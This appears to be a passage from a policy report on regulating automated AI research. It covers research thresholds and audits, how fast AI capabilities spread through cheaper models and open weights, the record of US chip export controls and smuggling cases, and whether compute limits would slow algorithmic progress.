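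This is the best argument that automated AI research can be regulated as a distinct activity. A rule that applied only to the internal work of a few large developers would not affect the supermarket or the hospital. It would also cover the research that Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 left out.

Even with good records, it can be unclear which work counts as AI research. When a company trains a better coding agent for its customers, it also gets a better researcher for itself, and both uses may come out of the same budget. *Comprehension Audits* mentions proposals to cap the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, which makes models more able. Under such a cap, managers would have an incentive to relabel experiments as product engineering or safety research. Some of the labels would be accurate, since safety researchers also train models and write tools for running experiments.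 Tax authorities face a similar problem when companies claim research tax credits, and they deal with it by auditing some of the claims.

Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that AI needs auditors too. Laws in California and New York make large developers describe how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, but neither provides a way to verify that developers follow their own plans. Early drafts of both laws would have required audits. Ball compares the laws without audits to one that made Walmart publish its income but let nobody check the figure. He wants private organisations to do the auditing under federal supervision, and notes that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. Auditing AI research would probably cost more, because the auditor would have to understand experiments that the company itself may have left largely to AI.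 It would also expose trade secrets, an objection biotechnology companies raised when governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Thresholds for risky research

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes restricting only the most dangerous part of automated AI research. Its report, by Fist and colleagues, came out on 6 August 2026 as a response to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues found the letter too vague to act on and turned it into a conditional plan:

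1. Specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each.
2. If a company crosses a threshold, give it incentives to move computing power and staff away from that activity. They could go to serving customers and building new applications, or to research that makes AI safer and society more resilient.

Under this plan, resources should go to ordinary use of AI, so its high civilian value becomes an advantage. AI could still improve much faster than it does now. The plan might also appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who expects automation to have only modest effects can accept a strict threshold, because they don't expect any company to reach it.

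The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, to write the guidelines with advice from American and foreign companies and independent evaluators. The guidelines would specify what level of risk is unacceptable, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how a company should divide its resources between making models more capable and keeping them under control. They would also identify safer lines of research. The institute does not yet ask companies to commit to any of this, or claim that present levels of automation justify such a commitment.

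The report also gives five criteria for policies. They should (1) target only serious and irreversible harms, (2) not slow the spread of existing AI, (3) be worth having even if the risks never appear, (4) not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and (5) not create powers that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 do quite well on the second criterion because they affected so little traffic, but badly on the fifth because one company decided which of its rivals' research to hinder.

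The proposal does not set a threshold. It leaves open whether to restrict activities above a certain speed, activities aimed at particular abilities, or something else. *Comprehension Audits* similarly finds that Chan and colleagues' metrics do not include a clear point at which automation becomes excessive.

Anthropic's risk assessment shows how hard it would be to apply a threshold based on speed. One sign the company looks for is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of its AI progress. In June 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5 had not caused one and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. METR's October estimate, roughly a doubling, is close to that threshold, but the estimate's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times extends from far below the threshold to well above it.

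Better data would narrow the range. The Institute for Progress wants companies to voluntarily publish how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and by people, how often people review each kind of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It would reserve legal requirements for information about risk management, such as safety plans and incident reports. But a regulator would need the voluntary figures to tell whether a company had crossed a threshold, and a company close to one would have the strongest reason not to publish them.

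## How fast do AI capabilities spread once they exist?

More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Centrifuge designs spread much further, but copying a design saved only the research. Each new owner still had to build a plant, install the machines and supply them with tonnes of uranium.

A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model's capabilities. Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026. According to *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026), the model has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive and take about two and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection. Running the model takes a server with several expensive chips, but anyone can rent such a server by the hour.

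A capability can spread when someone copies it, when its developer sells access more cheaply, or when a competitor trains an equally good model, and these happen at different speeds.

### The price of using a model

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach each score on five mathematics, science and games benchmarks at different dates over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. They also fall fastest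 when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason is that companies can charge extra until competitors catch up.

Other methods give much lower figures. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares list prices after adjusting for capability, speed and other features, and finds that they fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. Nearly all of the fall came from new models, while existing models kept roughly the same price. A September version of *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices fell by only about half each year. It also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models produce far more text while reasoning towards an answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that earlier estimates range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

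Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model at each score, whereas the two lower figures describe the market as a whole. People who want a particular capability will pick the cheapest model that has it, so Epoch AI's figure is probably the better guide to how many people can afford that capability. But research consists of long jobs, and Zhu's result suggests that these are getting cheaper much more slowly than exam questions. Sellers can also still cut customers off.

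### The cost of training an equal model

A competitor who trains a model of its own does not need the seller's permission. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the necessary compute falls. They first used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *A* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

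*A* = *k* · ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The estimate is very uncertain because *k* comes from only three families of four models each. Depending on the family, the yearly gain could range from none to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues get a central figure of ninefold if they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

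Small developers may gain less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements only help in large training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, billions of times less compute than a frontier run uses, algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient in ten years, or 1.35 times per year. An earlier estimate for the field was 22,000 times, or 2.7 times per year.

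### How long a fixed limit lasts

Such gains gradually undermine any rule based on a fixed amount of compute. Suppose a capability needs a training run of *C* FLOP today, and a rule covers every run larger than *c*. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, it will be *C* / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The rule stops covering the capability when this reaches *c*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*c*) / ln(*g*)

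years. If the capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁴ and *g* is 6, the rule works for 4.61 / 1.79, or about 2.6 years. The formula also gives the time before a developer who can only afford *c* is able to train such a model.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Basis for the figure | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts | Thousandfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | Very small training runs | 7.7 years | 15.4 years | 23.1 years |
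| 2.7 | Earlier estimate for the field | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 50 | Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

With *g* at 6, making the limit ten times lower gains only 1.3 years, and the rule then covers many more ordinary users. To keep up with algorithmic progress, a government would have to lower the limit sixfold every year, from 10²⁴ FLOP to less than 5 × 10²¹ after three years.

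A limit on spending would become outdated even sooner because chips also improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that AI chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years. Combined with the sixfold gain from algorithms, that makes *g* about 8.5, so a hundredfold margin lasts 2.2 years.

The formula assumes that *g* stays constant and that every developer gets the new algorithms at once. It also does not account for someone publishing the model.

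### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Epoch AI measures the lag by how much earlier a closed model reached the open model's score on its general capability index. Its *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for some skills, including about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for hacking. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less in 2025.

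These averages probably make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could say when an open model would reach that. *How far behind are open models?* likewise leaves out every score that no open model has reached yet, so the levels that take longest to match are missing from the average until an open model matches them.

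Amazon (2026) tested Ergo against both open and closed models. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| FrontierML, public machine-learning test | 24.5 | 29.6 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 42.9 | 6.4 |
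| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's private test | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

On the public coding test, the open models are level with the closed ones. They are much further behind on machine learning and on Ultra Long Horizon. Automated research depends heavily on both machine-learning skill and the ability to work for long periods. But Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on all four tests, just over seven months after OpenAI released it. Amazon chose the tests and wrote two of them, but the results fit Epoch AI's longer estimates for particular skills.

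A model can be months behind the most capable models and still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Leaders gain too

More efficient algorithms also help whoever has the most compute. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of efficiency gains: an access effect, where more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less, and a performance effect, where developers can build a better model on the same budget. If everyone gets the same improvements, the developer with the most compute stays ahead and usually discovers new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

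By the formula above, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute reaches each new capability about 2.6 years later if *g* is 6. If the follower doubles its compute every year, the wait is about 1.9 years. But among the leaders, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a follower that grows more slowly waits longer for each new capability.

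In practice, followers have caught up faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5. Less than six months later, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index with about an eleventh of the compute. With *g* at 6, a reduction that large should have taken 16 months. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the real difference in compute may be smaller. Algorithms may also be improving faster than sixfold a year, or Kimi's developer may have used distillation.

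In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, partly because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. He makes a good case that the leading developers can keep their customers, but his argument is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal only needs a model that is good enough for the crime. Pilz and colleagues add that a better model may not protect against a weaker one where attack is easier than defence. For example, a leading model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with an older one.

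The leaders' advantage does make modest control possible. Governments could require the few largest developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. This would warn everyone before other developers caught up, but it wouldn't stop them. At the current lag, a warning issued when the leader released its model would give about four to seven months' notice, and it would give more if inspectors could test the model before release. That is enough time to fix many software flaws, but not to negotiate a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention.

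### Does the know-how spread as fast as the models?

Publishing a model's weights does not reveal how its developer made it. OpenAI explained GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies.

Ergo suggests that a rich company can acquire much of this know-how quickly. Paul reports that Amazon built its training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months. Amazon estimates that its base model is 19.6 times as compute-efficient on code as the base version of Kimi K2, an older open model, and 5.9 times as efficient on documents. But Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and had trained models before, so a small group would probably need much longer.

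Automated AI research could make know-how easier to copy, because more of it would be in the model. A group that downloaded an open-weight model able to do research would get something like a research team, but not the leader's training data, practice environments, records of failed experiments or chips. Knowing about a method is also not enough to make it work, as Epoch AI's test of invention showed when the two newer models failed to match a published result.

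Automating AI research could also widen the gap between leading developers and followers. Pilz and colleagues point out that the developers with the most compute could run more and better automated researchers, whose discoveries would then let those developers get more out of the same compute. If they kept the discoveries secret, followers would no longer get the same improvements, and the lag could grow even while older models continued to spread.

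Researchers have not measured how far open-weight models trail in open-ended research. The closest test is FrontierML, on which the best open-weight model in Amazon's comparison scored about half as high as the best closed one, but it does not measure how well a model chooses research questions. Researchers also don't know how long a training method stays secret, or how much of a leading company's speed comes from its models rather than its data, staff and chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open questions how long various actors would need to reach a given capability and how developers could protect their algorithmic secrets. If most of the know-how is in the model, the ability to automate research could spread within months of a model's release. Followers will need much longer than the lag of open-weight models suggests if most of it is in unpublished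 methods and the people who use them.

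## What have controls on AI chips achieved so far?

Models can be copied as files and people can carry research methods in their heads, but AI chips have to be made in a factory. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best chips away from China. No government has made a bigger attempt to control AI by restricting one of its inputs.

### The supply chain

An AI chip begins as a design, usually Nvidia's. A factory prints the design onto silicon with lithography machines, which draw circuits with light. The processor then has to be joined to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. One company leads at each step:

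| Step | Leading supplier | Share | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | None on sale |
| Making chips for other companies | TSMC, Taiwan | 71% of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Samsung, China's SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, South Korea | 57% of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Samsung (22%), Micron (21%) |
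| AI chip design | Nvidia, United States | Over 60% of the world's AI computing power, early 2026 | Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |

The middle two rows come from the market researchers TrendForce and Counterpoint, and the last from Epoch AI. TSMC's 71% understates its position, because it makes roughly nine tenths of the most advanced chips.

Nvidia is the easiest of these companies to replace. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but they also depend on TSMC, which in turn depends on ASML's EUV machines. Those machines are therefore the closest thing to a chokepoint. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine, but that it had not yet made a working chip.

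Chipmakers can, however, make advanced chips without an EUV machine. ASML's older "immersion" machines use deep ultraviolet light, and a factory can get finer patterns out of them by exposing each layer several times, though this is slower and ruins more chips. SMIC used this method to make the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the phone as an early sign that the controls were failing.

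Most of what the table lists is outside the United States. The US government can restrict it through a rule that extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. It also relies on allied governments, as it did in CoCom, and ASML and the Japanese toolmakers lose sales when those governments agree to restrict exports.

### Four years of changing rules

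| Date | What changed | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for exporting top AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast but exchanged data more slowly |
| October 2023 | A stricter performance test, and a bar on sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere | Sales of the weaker H20, sales to shell companies, and renting chips abroad |
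| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more equipment | Chinese companies had stocked up on HBM beforehand |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The next administration never enforced it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the Nvidia H200 | Legal sales of a chip much faster than the H20 |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and limits on renting | Renting below a threshold |

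The Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers, giving close allies easy access to AI chips and limiting access for most others. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. The government had stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, but it allowed them again that summer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 chip for China with a review of each application. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, Nvidia may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that banned companies cannot use the chips remotely. The government added a 25% tariff, according to Chatham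 House.

If American customers bought a million H200s, the cap would let Nvidia send 500,000 to China. But Nvidia has stopped selling H200s there, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chinese government had itself been discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips.

### The rule of November 2026

Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent it from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to try to stop this. The rule took effect on 19 November and has three main parts.

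Under the first, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau considers diversion likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The second restricts renting. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one.

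Regulators calculate a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It takes about 760 H100s, enough to fill 95 standard servers, to reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so 333 of them reach the threshold.

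The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score as H100s. That is 2.7 times the new limit. The whole project used about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have taken five months on the 760 chips the limit allows, instead of about two. A run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 would take about seven years on 760 H100s working at 40% of their top speed. A Chinese laboratory can therefore still rent enough chips at one site to train a model that would have been good two years ago, but it could not train a frontier model there without a licence.

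The third part concerns Chinese companies that have chips made abroad. It narrows the ways a chip factory can show that a design from an unapproved company falls outside the controls. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights.

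Enforcement will depend heavily on what data-centre operators know about their customers. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for users, but the same chips can run a recommender or train a language model. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators, although training one model across them would be slow. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau suggests that some of these past arrangements broke the law, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

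### How chips reach China anyway

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known case. McGuire (2026) describes what happened in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing partly on *New York Times* reporting. Three weeks after the October 2023 rule blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore firm. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

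The Chinese technology company Alibaba nevertheless agreed to become Megaspeed's main customer. Megaspeed then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which sellers could ship without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States has blacklisted Inspur, but US export rules do not prohibit selling AI chips to a Chinese company in the United States.

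The Megaspeed case may involve two kinds of leak. If Alibaba used chips in a Megaspeed data centre in South-East Asia, the chips never entered China, and renting them may have been legal at the time. Investigators are also trying to find out whether Megaspeed sent chips on to China, which would have been illegal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, but how many of those chips were involved in each kind of leak is unknown.

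Federal prosecutors have uncovered more conventional smuggling. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Participants had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The same day, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved buyers in China.

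A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. The prosecutors allege that the group sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a South-East Asian company as part of a scheme to supply China, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now accepts that the company's chips are being smuggled. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone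 to Megaspeed, and McGuire describes Huang's answers as evasive.

### How many chips

The most careful public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers had to work from press reports, online advertisements and interviews with traders. The estimate predates what is now known about Megaspeed.

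The *Financial Times* later reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in the three months after the US government tightened the rules in April 2025. If we assume for illustration that each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 25,000 chips. At that price, the Texas case would have involved about 4,000 chips, and the $510 million Super Micro case nearly 13,000. The reported $12 billion in Megaspeed deals would cover 300,000, but that is the most that could have reached China through the company, since many of the chips may have stayed in South-East Asia.

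A count of chips can also mislead. An H100 has almost seven times the total processing performance of an H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia could sell to China legally. If all 140,000 smuggled chips were H100s, they would match about 940,000 H20s by that measure. The gap is much smaller for running a finished model. That depends more on memory speed, and the H20's memory is slightly faster.

Prices are another measure of how well the control works. The *Financial Times* found servers with eight B200s selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States, so a Chinese buyer gets about two thirds as many chips for the same money. That is a modest cost for a company with money to spend, and such a small premium suggests that smugglers could meet much of the demand. The premium does not include what Chinese companies lose in repairs and support, a loss that hurt Soviet factories that bought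 machines illegally.

### Has China been held back?

The United States has far more computing power than China. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its database of large AI clusters and China had about 15%. The database covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have reason to hide clusters built with smuggled chips, so the true gap may be smaller.

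Export controls are only one possible cause of that gap, because American companies also spend much more. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest about $53 billion in AI and cloud computing over three years, while Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion that year. But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, so the controls may explain part of the difference in spending.

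Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been an obstacle for the company and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on the next generation. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

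A technical report for other engineers is less likely to contain excuses than statements by executives, who may find it convenient to blame a foreign government for falling behind. Lin's remark is also the most relevant to automated AI research, because it suggests that companies short of chips cut back on experiments first, since turning away customers loses them money immediately.

The strongest evidence against the controls is the quality of Chinese models. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by only about four months overall. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute should be about 11 months behind. Chinese laboratories have done better than that, perhaps because they distill American models or have more compute than outsiders think. They are further behind on the long tasks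 and machine-learning work that automated research needs, and extra compute may matter most there.

Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers can get more out of weaker hardware. It cites DeepSeek's clever memory management and use of artificial training data. The general point is sound, but DeepSeek is a poor example of a laboratory managing without good chips. The H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 were as fast at arithmetic as H100s, and China could buy them because the 2022 rule had restricted the wrong feature. The case is evidence that a badly designed control failed, but it is weaker evidence about how a well-designed one would perform.

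### Chinese chips at home

The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have won. According to the market researcher IDC, Chinese companies supplied about 30% of the AI accelerators sold in China in 2024 and about 41% in 2025. Nvidia's revenue from China was $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, or about $4.3 billion a quarter. In its latest quarter it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips, according to Faisal, and it has told investors to expect no revenue from China in future.

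American satellite makers lost customers to European suppliers in a similar way. But Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022 and has pushed companies to buy Chinese chips, so some of this shift would have happened anyway.

Chinese chipmakers hold a growing share of their home market, but they probably still make too few chips to meet its needs. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output that year would provide at most 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia grew faster. Huawei is short of both advanced factory capacity and HBM, and some of its chips contain the dies it obtained from TSMC. Chinese chips would therefore probably still fail the American legal test for foreign availability on quantity, and even the best of them would probably fail on quality.

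The answer could change within a few years. If SMIC gets enough immersion lithography machines, or a Chinese company learns to make good HBM in large volumes, China could produce many more chips that are worse than Nvidia's but adequate. The United States would then have given up the Chinese market, and little of the delay caused by the controls would remain.

### Bills before Congress

Three bills in Congress would tighten the controls and make them harder for a president to relax. Their supporters have attached them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

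- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would ban exports of all ASML's immersion machines to China, according to McGuire. Faisal reports that allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line, and that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already there. An earlier version would have banned servicing outright.
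- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include them. He was the last leader whose approval the bills needed, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in a Saudi business newspaper. McGuire expects all three to pass by the end of the year, but as of 5 December neither chamber had voted on the final defence bill.

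The MATCH Act is the most ambitious of the bills because it targets China's ability to make chips as well as buy them. It would also require the most from allies. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Dutch government would have to accept the loss or face American pressure. China objected as soon as the bills entered the defence package in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

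The Megaspeed affair showed that officials in Washington don't know where the chips are, a weakness the Chip Security Act would address. Nvidia has begun to act before the law requires it, and will make smaller cloud companies outside the United States install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where processors are. Tracking could reveal a diversion within days, but smugglers would try to disable the software, and the government would still need a way to recover the chips.

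### Controls against a rival

None of these measures was designed to slow AI research everywhere. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, said it would "help protect America’s lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Huang told the Senate that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The H200 licences follow the same principle, since exporters must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers.

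The controls affect who gets the chips much more than how many are made. TSMC and the memory makers have struggled to meet demand, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China usually goes to someone else, often one of the American companies that have gone furthest in automating AI research. If the controls have slowed this research in China, they may have sped it up slightly in the United States.

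## Would limiting computing power limit automated AI research?

American export controls change who gets AI chips, but governments could also use chips to limit what their owners do with them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the standard case for this. They argue that compute is easier to govern than the data and algorithms that AI developers also need, for four reasons:

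- It is detectable. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can measure and verify amounts of computing power.
- Its supply is concentrated. A few companies dominate chip design, lithography and manufacture.

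By this account, compute is the part of AI that looks most like fissile material, and an appendix to the paper compares it with uranium. The paper describes twelve ways to use compute in regulation, from making cloud companies report large training runs to physically limiting how many chips can work together. The 19 authors disagree about which of these, if any, would be desirable.

They also note that better algorithms and chips make a limit less effective, that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and that companies have reasons to evade the rules. The first safeguard they recommend is to exempt small-scale computing, which would protect privacy and spare ordinary users. This exemption is sensible for rules about frontier models, but it could also exempt a large part of AI research.

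### Three uses of chips

An automated research project needs chips to run its agents, to test their ideas in small experiments, and to confirm the best ideas in large training runs.

Running a trained model (inference) takes relatively few chips. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that it was serving its two main models to all its users with about 1,800 H800 chips on average. In one day these chips produced 168 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is about 97,000 simultaneous streams of text at 20 tokens a second each. A research agent built on a frontier model would need much more chip time than a chatbot conversation, but even if it needed a hundred times as much, the same chips could run nearly a thousand agents around the clock.

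A small experiment can run on one standard server with eight H100s, which draws about 10 kilowatts. A centrifuge plant would need three times as much power to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium in a year, and inspectors already struggle to find centrifuge plants.

Large confirming runs are much easier to detect. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 24,000 H100s for four months at 40% of their top speed, and the site would draw more than 30 megawatts. Such a site would be hard to hide from satellites or from the electricity company. A limit on compute would therefore be easiest to enforce on these runs, and how much it slowed research would depend on how badly researchers need large runs.

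### How large the experiments have to be

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. About half had taken less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s can perform in under four days. Barnett concluded that even a strict cap on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His colleague Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026).

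The catalogue probably understates how much computing power research needs. It includes only published ideas that worked, while a laboratory also uses computing power on experiments that fail. It also counts every improvement equally, although a few may account for most of the progress.

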